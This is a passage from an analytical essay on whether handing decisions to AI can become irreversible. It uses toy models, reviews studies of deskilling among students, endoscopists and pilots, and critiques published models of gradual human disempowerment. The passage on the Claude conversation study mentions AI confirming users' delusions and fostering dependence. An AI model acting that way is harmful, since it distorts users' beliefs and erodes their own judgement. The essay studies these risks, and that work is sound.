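The reasoning is valid if "position" covers everything that matters for going back. A traveller who can get from each town on a road to the previous one can get from the last town to the first. So if a long series of reversible steps can end in an irreversible loss, one of the premises must be false. The first premise covers only undoing a step soon after taking it, but people who reverse the whole series undo the earliest steps last, long after taking them. The second equates getting a task back with getting back the whole earlier position, including the staff, money and knowledge that went with it.

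*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) examines which actions by AI agents people can reverse. If an agent edits a file, its owner can restore a saved copy, but doing so may erase work that a colleague has added since. In one of the paper's database tests, removing a table that an agent had created made the database look as it had before, but also destroyed a row that someone else had entered in the meantime. The paper sets three requirements for exact restoration: someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person responsible must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed version. Few handovers in a government or a large firm would meet all three for long.

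### Where the walk back fails

The simplest failure is that the total cost of reversing every step can exceed the budget, even when reversing any one step is affordable. Suppose a hospital has £10 million to spare, and retraining staff to take back a task costs £2 million. It can take back any five of the tasks it has handed over, but not six. If the money renews each year, the hospital can still take everything back over several years, so this failure is temporary unless something else gets worse in the meantime.

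Steps that can each be undone often can't all be undone, because the chance to undo each one expires. For example, an office might hand over one function a month. It can take functions back only one at a time, starting with the latest. Each takes a month, and the office must start on it within three months of its handover, before the old staff find other jobs. If the office changes its mind just after a handover, it can start taking back the latest function immediately. A month later it can start on the one before, which it handed over two months earlier. By the time it can start on the next, four months will have passed since that handover, and the staff will have gone. Each function was recoverable when the office handed it over, but the office can never recover more than two.

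Later steps can also build on earlier ones. If a tax authority uses one AI system to decide appeals, and a second system learns from those decisions how to set fines, returning appeals to human staff will disrupt the fines. Undoing the steps in reverse order avoids this problem as long as one body controls both systems. If the second system belongs to another ministry, the tax authority cannot remove it first.

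Other people's actions can prevent someone from going back, even when the steps themselves remain easy to undo. Once all the rivals of CBS News's hypothetical hammer manufacturer have automated and cut their prices, the manufacturer will go bankrupt if it is the only one to rehire staff. The manufacturers could still go back together if they had a way to agree on it. An army that has handed its decisions to faster machines could lose a war if it went back alone.

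A step may also have been irreversible from the start without anyone knowing. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on Git, a program that tracks versions of files. A draft register had classed Git's "commit" command, which saves a version, as exactly reversible. But when they ran the command partway through merging two versions, the documented way of undoing it failed to restore everything, although another way might have worked. Sufi also reviewed the draft's ratings of 148 software tools, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions. He agreed with 75 and judged 67 of the other 73 tools to be harder to reverse than the draft said. This was not an independent check, so it gives no error rate, but it suggests that people can easily disagree about what is reversible, even in software. Small error rates also add up over many steps. If each of 100 steps has an independent 99% chance of being reversible,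 the chance that all of them are is about 37%.

### An agency with twelve units

The remaining failure matters most for delegation because it can happen without a deadline, a rival or a hidden mistake. Each step may reduce people's recovery capacity, which is the skills, staff, institutions, authority and will they need to take delegated decisions back.

Suppose that an agency starts with 12 units of recovery capacity. Each handover uses up one unit, because experienced people leave and the rest get less practice. Taking a function back costs one unit as well, since someone has to retrain staff and rewrite procedures. Spent capacity does not return. After *k* handovers the agency has 12 − *k* units left. A full return, which means undoing the whole series, costs *k* units, so the agency can afford it only if

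*k* ≤ 12 − *k*, or *k* ≤ 6.

The seventh handover is the point of no return, because undoing all seven would take seven units and the agency has only five. Undoing just the latest handover takes one unit, so the agency can still do that through the eleventh.

| Handovers made | Capacity left | Cost of full return | Can it undo the latest? | Functions it can no longer recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
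| 3 | 9 | 3 | Yes | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | Yes | 0 |
| 7 | 5 | 7 | Yes | 2 |
| 9 | 3 | 9 | Yes | 6 |
| 11 | 1 | 11 | Yes | 10 |
| 12 | 0 | 12 | No | 12 |

After each handover from the seventh to the eleventh, a manager who asks whether the agency could reverse its latest decision will be told, correctly, that it could, but by the eleventh the agency can no longer recover ten of its functions.

Undoing the seventh handover would not make the agency safe again. Before that handover, it had six functions outside and six units left. If it makes the handover and then reverses it, it again has six functions outside but only four units. It needs six units to bring all the functions back, so it still cannot fully return.

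The agency's surplus is its remaining capacity minus the number of functions it has handed over and not taken back. The agency can take back every function as long as the surplus is not negative. Each handover lowers the surplus by two, because capacity falls by one and the number of functions outside the agency rises by one. Taking a function back lowers both numbers by one, so the surplus stays the same. Nothing the agency can do raises the surplus, so once it is negative, it stays negative. The second premise of the walk-back argument is therefore wrong, because taking a function back does not restore the surplus lost in handing it over.

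These numbers are invented, and the result depends on the rule that spent capacity does not return. Suppose taking a function back restores the unit it used, because officials regain their skill by resuming the work. Even after eleven handovers, the agency could then take back every function by reusing its one remaining unit, though it would end up with one unit of capacity instead of twelve. It would lose the ability to take everything back only when it could no longer undo even the latest handover. If each return restored half a unit, the point of no return would move only from the seventh handover to the eighth.

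The result also does not hold if handovers use up no capacity. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) argues that a hospital, court or school can adopt AI and keep its human capacity, provided that it maintains that capacity as part of the system. An agency that did so could undo twelve handovers with its twelve units. But maintenance costs money every year and pays off only if someone wants to undo a handover. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) describes how each decision to delegate can be justified by who currently does the work better, while the decisions together widen the gap in ability on which later ones depend. Whether real organisations resemble the agency depends partly on two empirical questions: how much skill people lose when they delegate and how quickly they regain it.

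Guidance on delegation tends to consider reversibility one task at a time. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), for example, calls for stricter controls on irreversible tasks, such as making a financial trade or deleting a database, than on reversible ones, such as drafting an email. This is sensible for individual tasks, but it would place the agency's first eleven handovers under the looser controls.

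### What "irreversible" means

The agency's units hide some differences between kinds of loss. In one sense every act is irreversible, because nobody can get the time back. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) gives the example of playing tennis for an afternoon instead of working. Whether an act counts as irreversible depends on how people describe it, and Sunstein suggests that there may be no sharp line between reversible and irreversible acts. For most losses it makes more sense to ask how much reversal would cost. Nobody can bring back the dead, but people can restore many damaged landscapes at great expense.

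*Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, by the economist Aviel Verbruggen (2013), defines reversibility in a way that suits institutions, as the ability to maintain and restore the way a system performs its function. Reversibility comes in degrees, which depend on how long the effects last, what it costs to revoke the action, and whether something else can replace what was lost. A tax authority could therefore take back its appeals with any forty officials who can decide them as well as the original forty did. Under this definition, the cost of revoking an action also depends on when people try to revoke it, which the walk-back argument ignores.

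To call a loss irreversible, people also have to say how much time they are allowing for recovery. In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 91 scientific articles that relied on these concepts and found that about three quarters never defined them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines a change as irreversible on a given timescale if natural recovery would take substantially longer than that timescale. Buhr and colleagues also cite two influential studies that distinguish a political horizon of less than a century from an ethical one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. If people lost control of their institutions for 300 years and then regained it, the loss would be irreversible on the political horizon and reversible on the ethical one. Because the loss would end, it would not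 be ruin in the strict sense that Taleb and colleagues use, but it would outlast everyone alive when it began.

*The Concept of Irreversibility* (Manson, 2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of "irreversibility". For delegation, it is more useful to distinguish physical, economic and political irreversibility, because each kind either has a different remedy or has none.

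A loss is physically irreversible if no amount of money or agreement would restore what people need, for example because an office deleted its only records of how it used to decide cases, or because the last person who knew an unwritten method died. A loss is economically irreversible if people know how to reverse it but cannot afford to, or would spend more than they would gain. Economists often use "irreversible" more narrowly, for spending that nobody can recover, such as money spent on an advertising campaign. A loss is politically irreversible if people have the skills and money to reverse it, but nobody with the authority to order the reversal will do so, perhaps because those who profit from the new arrangement can block it.

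In practice these kinds overlap. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that an organisation may keep both the legal authority and the physical means to switch a system off, and still find it very hard to do so because it has no workable alternative and the shutdown would interrupt services that people need. Delay can also turn one kind into another. A government that puts off a return for twenty years because ministers cannot agree may find, once they do agree, that the people who could have taught the work have died.

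Economists call the value of keeping a choice open option value. Sunstein takes the idea from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who considered whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to logging. If officials do not yet know how much the forest is worth, and logging would destroy it for good, they should count the lost chance to decide later as one of the losses from logging. In the agency example, every handover uses up one unit, but the seventh also removes the option of full return, and the agency will miss that loss if it counts only units.

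Sunstein's objection that precautions carry their own risks applies here too, since every option may involve irreversible losses. Even the money spent on avoiding such a loss, such as an agency's wages for a reserve of trained officials, cannot be recovered. Option value is a reason to pay something to keep the ability to reverse a decision. How much to pay depends on what people would give up and how likely they are to need that ability.

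### The proposed reversibility threshold

A loss that could be reversed may still be permanent if nobody ever has a good enough reason to reverse it. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) develops a theory of how this could happen in a government that relies on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. In this theory, public attention goes to visible crises, so institutions spend their money and experts on those and neglect prevention. Human judgement comes to look slow and expensive, so institutions use it less, and it decays. Sahoo proposes that this decline has a "reversibility threshold". Past it, an institution could in principle rebuild its expertise, but no rational institution would choose to, because rebuilding would take large and sustained spending in competition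 with AI systems that already do the work.

Unlike the simple agency example, the proposal recognizes that people can become unwilling to return before they become unable to. Suppose the agency's directors think a full return is worth at most four units. They will refuse from the fifth handover onwards, although the agency would still have enough units for one through the sixth.

Sahoo describes the threshold inconsistently. In the main text, an institution past the threshold could rebuild but will not. In an appendix, recovery becomes infeasible "even if political will exists". A new law or a change of government could overcome the first problem but not the second.

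The mathematics does not settle which is right. In Sahoo's model, *C* is an institution's human decision-making capacity and *D* is the share of decisions that it delegates. *U* is 1 in a year when the capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. Capacity changes from one year to the next according to

*C*ₜ₊₁ = *C*ₜ(1 − 0.08*D*ₜ − 0.09*U*ₜ).

Nothing in this equation can raise *C*. Capacity falls in every year with any delegation, and an institution can at best keep it constant by delegating nothing and using all of its capacity. Irreversibility is therefore an assumption of the model, not a result. Sahoo varies the two rates of decay, finds that the threshold always arrives, after 8 to 50 years depending on the rates, and takes this as evidence that the threshold is real. But changing the speed of a decline cannot test whether the decline is reversible, and Sahoo never specifies what level of capacity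 the threshold is. In one chart, Sahoo also describes capacity recovering under a full set of reforms, which the equation does not allow.

Adding a small amount of rebuilding to the equation removes the point of no return. Without rebuilding, an institution that delegates everything and makes no use of human capacity loses 17% of its remaining capacity each year. If it also trains enough people each year to restore 5% of its original capacity, capacity settles at about 29% of the original level, whether it starts above or below that level. The equation would have a threshold only if rebuilding got harder as capacity fell, for example because only skilled people can train new ones.

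Park, Kim and Han (2026) include this effect in *The enrichment paradox*. In their model, people learn faster when they already have some skill, and a small term represents the skill that schools and training could restore even if nobody had any. Recovery is therefore always possible, but it starts slowly. Park and colleagues call near-total dependence practically irreversible and write that a society which delegated for a decade would need centuries to recover. Their sensitivity analysis gives a milder impression. When they cut the baseline capacity for relearning by a factor of 25, from 0.25 to 0.01, recovery took 2.8 times as long. They also say that their tipping point is a hypothesis derived from the model and that nobody has yet observed it.

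Their model does support one part of Sahoo's case. Recovery requires people to practise without AI, but people in the model delegate more as their ability falls further behind the AI's. Someone would have to keep delegation low throughout relearning, when human work would compare worst with the AI's. This is a plausible reason for an institution not to rebuild its skills even if it could.

Sahoo's historical evidence is weaker. In a study of the United States federal budget, Sahoo calculates that spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and never recovered after the financial crisis, even when the economy did. The case does not involve AI, and governments may have been able to restore the spending but had other priorities. The figures also look doubtful. Sahoo puts prevention at about 86% of all federal spending in 2007 and 52% in 2024, which would make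 the whole federal budget around $175 billion, when it is actually trillions of dollars.

The remaining claim is about incentives. Institutions that gain little from rebuilding human expertise may never rebuild it, and the cost probably rises the longer they wait. But the point at which they give up depends on what they stand to gain, so it can change. Human expertise could look valuable again after a serious AI failure, or if a law funded it separately. Sahoo recommends protected budgets for prevention and a requirement that people deliberate on major decisions, both of which would change these incentives.

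### A loss that people could reverse but never will

Suppose people keep the skills, money and legal power to take back their decisions but never use them. There is a good argument that this isn't ruin, because they could still recover control. People could go back to copying books by hand and probably never will, but nobody considers that a catastrophe. If every permanent change of habit counted as ruin, precaution restricted to ruin would again cover almost everything.

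People who could leave a bad state but never do lose just as much as people who cannot leave. Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as a lasting loss of meaningful influence and the permanent absence of realistic means to restore it. Because the means must be realistic, a right of withdrawal that exists only on paper does not count.

A better answer depends on why nobody goes back. If people understand what they have given up and could return if they decided to, but prefer not to, their choice is not ruin, even if others think it a bad one. The hammer manufacturers' situation is different if each wants to return but will do so only if the rest do too. They lack a way to act together, and if nobody can create one, the industry as a whole cannot go back.

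The most troubling case is when delegation itself has destroyed people's will to take back control. Citizens might learn about their government only through the systems that run it, and officials might all have forgotten that people once decided these matters differently. Will is part of recovery capacity, so losing it through delegation is no different in principle from losing staff or money. If the loss were permanent and extended to society as a whole, it would be ruin even though every legal power remained in place.

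Claims that people will never change their minds still deserve suspicion. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that a failure to recover by some date does not prove a loss permanent, and that anyone who calls a loss permanent must explain why recovery would remain impossible. Unwillingness to change is a weaker explanation than the destruction of records or the death of everyone with a skill, because societies have abandoned practices that lasted thousands of years, such as slavery.

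It is also hard to tell whether people freely accept the AI system or have lost the will to go back, because in both cases they say they are content. One partial test is to let them experience the alternative, for instance by having officials decide a sample of tax appeals for a year and letting the public compare the results. If people still prefer the AI system, their preference deserves more trust. If the authority can no longer find anyone able to run the trial, it has lost the ability to go back as well as the will.

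## Evidence that delegation weakens the ability to take decisions back

What happens to people's skills when AI does their work partly determines whether real organisations lose recovery capacity as the twelve-unit agency did. Researchers have run several good experiments on this, but most test people within minutes of using AI, and only a few studies have followed working professionals for months. Recovery also depends on whether people have forgotten a skill or never learned it, because relearning a job is usually faster than learning it for the first time.

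### Students and trainees

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes a randomised trial with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Each class had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in which a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked through practice problems, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. During practice, some classes had only textbooks and notes. Others had a chat interface to GPT-4 much like ChatGPT. The rest had a tutor version of GPT-4 that had the teachers' solutions in its instructions and gave hints instead of answers.

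Students with the chat interface scored 48% higher than the textbook group in practice but 17% lower on the exams, and they did not notice that they had learned less. The exam gap was about five percentage points, since the textbook group averaged only 32%. Students with the tutor version scored 127% higher than the textbook group in practice, and their exam results were indistinguishable from that group's. The most common message to the chat interface was a request for the answer. Bastani and colleagues think that relying on these answers did more harm than the errors in them, even though GPT-4 got only about half of the practice problems right.

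The trial is strong evidence that unrestricted help from AI can hinder learning. It provides little evidence about forgetting, because the students were still practising material they had not yet mastered. Each session also had its own topic and exam, so the 17% is an average gap between groups, not a loss that built up over the four sessions. The success of the tutor version is less reassuring about delegation than about schools, because students using it still solved the problems themselves, whereas an authority that gives tax appeals to an AI system does so to spare its officials from deciding them.

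Adults show a similar effect after a much shorter time. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. In the second fractions experiment, participants took a short test of basic ability and then worked through eleven problems, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. Among the 585 participants analysed, those who had used AI solved 71% of the final three problems, compared with 77% for those who had worked alone.

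The first experiment had found a larger gap, 57% against 74%, but its design exaggerated the difference. Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems. Weak participants in the AI group could meet this threshold by copying from the AI, so the control group lost more of its weakest members. The second experiment fixed this by excluding people based on the test they took beforehand.

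Liu and colleagues also counted how often people skipped a problem, which they treat as a sign of giving up. In the first experiment, participants who had lost the AI skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% in the control group. In the second, they skipped 10%, compared with 7%, a difference that could be due to chance. A real drop in persistence would matter for delegation because the capacity to recover control depends partly on the will to do so. But these participants were paid the same whether they tried or not, and some may have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing the AI.

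How people used the AI seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, the 61% who said they mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. This comparison is weaker evidence than the randomised one because people chose how to use the AI, although the groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, has the same limitation. Participants who asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, against 3.86 for those who had not asked, but people who found the puzzles hard may have been more likely to ask.

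AI can also build skills that outlast the session in which people use it. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, surgical trainees practised using a surgical robot to stitch wounds in kidneys outside the body. Those who saw an expert's path displayed as they worked did better than the control group even in sessions without the display, and were ahead on six key measures at the final assessment. They controlled the instruments throughout, so the guidance added to their practice instead of replacing it.

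*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews several experiments of this kind and concludes that they do not by themselves establish a lasting loss of skill. A six-point gap after 15 minutes could fade by the next morning or grow with daily use.

### Endoscopists and pilots

The best-known evidence of professionals losing a skill they already had comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that might become cancerous. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced such software. The study included only procedures performed without the software. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous growth, in 28.4%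 of 795 procedures in the three months before and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after, a relative fall of about 21%.

Missed adenomas can become cancers, so a fall of this size would harm patients. But the study by Budzyń and colleagues was not randomised, so the patients who had unassisted procedures may have differed between the two periods. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also cites an earlier randomised trial in which this class of software did not improve detection, which makes it less obvious why doctors would come to depend on it. They might still have come to depend on it, since people can rely on a tool that does not help them.

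Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using the software, and measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before, 26.7% with the software and 27.2% after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and was 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors' final share was not significantly different from their first.

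These results conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors is uncertain enough to be compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the final phase, too few to show much about them individually. The Polish doctors performed their unassisted procedures while their centres were routinely using the software, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, and the experienced ones then performed about 170 colonoscopies each. If they had lost some skill, they might have regained it early in that phase, and the average would hide the dip. Neither study tested this explanation. If it is right, people do lose skill but soon regain it when they go back to doing the work.

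Colonoscopy software also takes over very little, since the doctor still steers the camera, watches the screen and decides what to remove. Aviation provides better evidence of what happens when a machine does most of a job for years. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and turned off various automatic systems. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, mostly in aircraft with a computer that handles navigation.

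The 16 pilots could still handle the aircraft with the autopilot and its on-screen guidance switched off. They made few serious errors of course, speed or altitude, although only two of them ever practised flying that way. They were much worse at navigating. All of them had trained on the older radio equipment, but none still practised using it on its own, and only one completed the test without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which a pilot who cannot land must break off the approach, and six then failed to fly the published heading. When the experimenters made one heading indicator drift, 15 pilots noticed a problem, but only nine identified it.

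Casner and colleagues never tested these pilots before they began using automation, so some of the weakness may have predated it. However, the pattern matches a 1971 experiment they describe, in which pilots who stopped flying for four months kept most of their hand-eye skill but became much worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of the flight.

Attention may be part of the reason. In *Thoughts in Flight* (Casner and Schooler, 2014), 18 pilots flew a simulated arrival into New York and reported every two minutes what they were thinking about. When the flight was going to plan, 21% of their thoughts were unrelated to it, compared with 7% when they were missing a target altitude or speed. Automation also freed them to think ahead, as its designers had hoped. In the later study by Casner and colleagues, pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigational errors.

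The pilots could still fly the aircraft by hand, but they were weaker at keeping track of its position and diagnosing failures, which they need to do to judge when to take over. This is worrying for anyone who may need to take decisions back. Officials who had supervised an AI system for years might likewise remember how to decide an appeal but no longer recognise that the system had started deciding appeals badly.

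### Signs of dependence in everyday use

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined how much of their judgement people hand over in ordinary life, which tests of skill do not show. The study used 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude is an AI model made by Anthropic, where several of the researchers worked. The paper calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. The researchers searched for conversations that could push someone in one of these directions, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion or wrote every message that a user sent to a romantic partner.

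Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorting the user's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe dependence, where a user cannot function without the AI, occurred in more than one in 10,000. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. At 100 million conversations a day, even 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations.

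The study mostly measures potential for harm. Only 0.018% of conversations contained clear signs that someone had acted against their own values, such as regret over a message the AI wrote, but people who felt such regret may never have returned to say so. Another Claude model graded the conversations. Its grades were within one level of those given by humans more than 95% of the time, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

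In conversations on which users had left feedback, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although the kind of people leaving feedback may have changed. Users also gave conversations with these risks a thumbs-up more often than average. People may enjoy handing over their judgement, at least at the time, which could make them less likely to want to take decisions back. A company that trained its models on such ratings could encourage people to hand over more.

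In interviews for *Resume-ing Control* (2026), many recruiters described being reluctant to do tasks by hand, or finding it difficult, once they had used AI for them. One said of reading résumés, "I'm not going to read that." Such remarks cannot show whether a recruiter has lost the skill or only the inclination, but an employer who wanted people to do the work again would have to deal with both.

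Sharma and colleagues distinguish disempowerment from loss of skill. Someone who uses GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill but is no less able to live by their own values. A person can also be disempowered without losing skill, for example by letting an AI system write a public comment that misstates their views when they could have written a good one. The study therefore provides little evidence about people's ability to take decisions back. It also excludes purely technical tasks and covers only consumer conversations, so it misses much of the delegation inside firms and governments.

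### A model of capability and delegation

None of these studies lasted long enough to show whether a loss of skill feeds on itself. Park and colleagues address that question with their model of relearning, which tracks human capability *H*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and delegation *D*, the share of tasks that people give to AI. The first equation gives the rate at which capability changes:

d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*.

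The first term describes learning, which is faster when people have some skill (*H* + *ε*), have more left to learn (1 − *H*) and do more of the tasks themselves (1 − *D*). The learning rate *α* sets the speed, and *ε*, normally 0.01, is the small contribution of schools and training. The second term describes forgetting, which happens at rate *β* in proportion to both people's skill and the share of work they delegate.

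The second equation describes delegation:

d*D*/d*t* = *γ*(*K* − *H*)*D*(1 − *D*) + *δD*(1 − *D*)*D̄*.

Here *K* is the AI's capability. In the first term, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and less when it is worse, and *γ* sets how strongly they respond. The second term is social pressure, which has strength *δ* and grows with the average level of delegation *D̄*. Because both terms contain *D*(1 − *D*), delegation changes slowly when almost nobody or almost everybody delegates. In the model, social pressure can only increase delegation, so nobody delegates less because their colleagues do the work themselves.

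The model has two stable states, meaning it returns to them after a small disturbance. In one, people keep all their skill and delegate nothing. This state is stable as long as *K* is below 1. In the other, people have no skill and delegate everything. This state is stable no matter how weak the AI is, because people with no skill are even weaker.

In the model, the stable state a society reaches depends on where it starts. With the baseline settings (*α* = 0.05, *β* = 0.03, *γ* = *δ* = 0.5) and an AI capability of 0.85, the two equations also balance at a point between the stable states, with human skill *H* at about 0.94 and delegation *D* at about 0.09. From that point, a small change could move a society toward either stable state. If the model were right, people could be close to becoming dependent while they still had nearly all of their skill and did nine tenths of the work.

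Park and colleagues also simulated 100 people over 200 time steps, with random variation between them, and repeated this 50 times at each level of AI capability. Average human capability stayed high until AI capability reached about 0.8, then fell steeply. To estimate *K* for real systems, they divided each AI model's score by an expert human's on four tests, capped each result at 1 and averaged them. The tests cover general knowledge, short programming problems, medical licensing and the American bar exam.

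| AI capability in the simulation | Average human capability at the end | AI models with about that score |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 | GPT-3.5 (0.57), March 2023 |
| 0.85 | 0.594 | GPT-4 (0.86), March 2023 |
| 0.90 | 0.162 | None listed |
| 0.95 | 0.045 | GPT-4o (0.94), May 2024; GPT-4.1 (0.96), April 2025 |

The figure of 0.594 is an average over simulated people, some of whom keep a high level of skill while others lose nearly everything, so it does not mean that everyone has lost about two fifths of what they knew.

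### Problems with the threshold

By this table, AI passed the threshold in March 2023, and by the following year it had reached a level at which human capability should eventually fall to around a twentieth. No study of students or professionals has found a fall close to that size. The largest measured among professionals, in the Polish colonoscopy study, was about a fifth, and the Norwegian study found none. Park and colleagues could reply that the collapse takes time and that test scores overstate what AI can do at work, which they acknowledge. Passing the bar exam, for instance, does not show that a system could run a law office. But if the scores do not measure *K*, nobody knows whether real AI systems are above or below 0.85.

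The forgetting rates do not lend the threshold much support either. Park and colleagues estimated each one from a single decline and a single length of exposure. For a decline of 17% over four sessions, the formula is

*β* = −ln(1 − 0.17) / 4 ≈ 0.047 per session.

This method adjusts one number to match one observation, so it can fit any decline perfectly. Park and colleagues concede that the fits cannot serve as a test.

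Some of the inputs are also unsuitable. In the study by Bastani and colleagues, students had a new topic and a new exam in each session, so the 17% figure does not measure a decline over four sessions. The Polish figure is an average over the three months after the software arrived, but Park and colleagues treat it as the level reached after twelve weeks. If skill fell steadily from the first day, the true rate of decline would be about twice their estimate.

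Park and colleagues cite *Thoughts in Flight* for a 38% failure rate among pilots, but that study was about wandering attention. The figure matches a different study, by Casner and colleagues, in which six of sixteen pilots failed to fly the right heading after breaking off an approach. On the other seven navigational tasks, the failure rate ranged from zero to 44%. If Park and colleagues had instead used the task of tuning a radio station, which one pilot got wrong, their forgetting rate would have been about a seventh as large.

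Their broadest test uses mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. With three adjustable numbers, the first equation accounts for about 95% of the variation. But they used internet adoption to measure delegation, and nearly all of the data predate ChatGPT. They also supplied adoption as an input, so the test does not cover the second equation, on which the threshold depends. More than half of the fall in developed countries' average score came after 2018, a period that includes the pandemic school closures.

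The threshold also depends on the starting point. The simulated people begin with a capability of about 0.8 and already delegate about a tenth of their tasks. An AI with a capability of 0.85 is better than most of them from the first step, so delegation starts to rise at once. Park and colleagues report in their supplement that if people instead begin with a capability of 0.95 and delegate 2% of their tasks, human capability stays near 1 for every AI capability below 1. The 0.85 figure is therefore not a general limit on how capable AI can safely become.

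### Why the model locks people in

Park and colleagues put the timescale for recovering from zero skill at 1/(*αε*), which is 100/*α* when *ε* is 0.01. With the baseline learning rate, that is 2,000 time units, and their supplement gives about this long for regaining half of full capability. Their own first equation gives a much shorter time. If people stop delegating completely, *D* is zero and the forgetting term disappears, leaving

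d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*).

Integrating from zero skill gives the time needed to reach any level *H*:

*t* = ln[(*H* + *ε*) / (*ε*(1 − *H*))] / [*α*(1 + *ε*)].

For recovery to half of full capability with *ε* = 0.01, the fraction inside the logarithm is 0.51/0.005 = 102. Its logarithm is about 4.62, and dividing by 1.01*α* gives *t* ≈ 4.6/*α*. With *α* = 0.05, this recovery takes about 92 time units, less than a twentieth of the 2,000 in the supplement.

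The longer estimate comes from assuming that people keep learning as slowly as they do at the start. In the equation, each gain in skill speeds up the next, so early progress is close to exponential. Even if *ε* were ten times smaller, reaching the halfway point would take only about 46 more units. Elsewhere in the paper, Park and colleagues give a recovery time of 77.8 units, much closer to the equation's solution than to 2,000. Relearning is still slower than forgetting. Under full delegation, skill halves in about 23 units, while regaining half of it from nothing takes about four times as long.

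It is unclear how many years this would take, because Park and colleagues fitted forgetting rates per session, per week and per month, and the simulated time unit has no fixed length. If it is a week, 92 units is less than two years. At the lower learning rate they fitted to school scores, 0.013, recovery would take about 350 units. If those units are years, this supports their claim that recovery could take centuries. But at that rate, children who start school with almost no mathematics would also need centuries to learn half of it, so the rate can hardly measure how fast people learn.

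If relearning does not trap people in the model, the second equation must. If a law fixed delegation at some level below 1, the first equation would have only one resting point. Capability would move towards it from any starting level, so there would be no point of no return. For example, if people had to do half of all tasks themselves, capability would settle at about 0.41, whether they began as experts or with no skill.

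The trap appears only when people are free to choose how much to delegate. Suppose a society has lost all of its skill, has an AI of capability 0.9, and cuts delegation to 10%. If it then lets people choose, delegation climbs back to 90% in about 6.5 time units, when relearning has hardly begun. To escape, people would have to avoid delegating until they were better than the AI, which would take about 135 time units. If the AI's capability were 1, they could never surpass it, and delegation would resume whenever the restriction ended.

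In the model, lock-in therefore comes mostly from the continuing incentive to delegate. This makes the dependent state easier to leave than Park and colleagues suggest, because a government could change the incentive, and people would then relearn at a reasonable pace. This is only partly reassuring, because the incentive grows as AI improves. It is also better supported than the model's threshold, since it depends only on people preferring to hand work to whoever does it better.

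### From individual skill to control over society

Even a perfect model of skill would cover only part of recovery capacity. The experiments measured what individuals could do after losing access to their AI, but none tested whether a hospital, airline or ministry could take back a function it had handed over.

An organisation can cope with many of its members forgetting a skill. To decide appeals itself, a tax authority needs enough people who know how and can teach others, along with records of how it used to do so. If half of its officials lost the skill completely and the other half kept it, the authority could still recover, even though average skill would have fallen sharply. Much would depend on which skills survived. Forgetting an old filing system would do little harm, but an authority that could no longer recognise a wrongly decided appeal would not know when to step in.

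People can also lose control while keeping their skills. Parliament might pass a law making the AI system's decisions final, or the forty officials might find better jobs elsewhere. In either case, the officials would still score well on a test. Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with this kind of loss. Sharma and colleagues suggest that an intermediate stage may come first, in which teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, and the results gradually stop reflecting what the people in those teams value.

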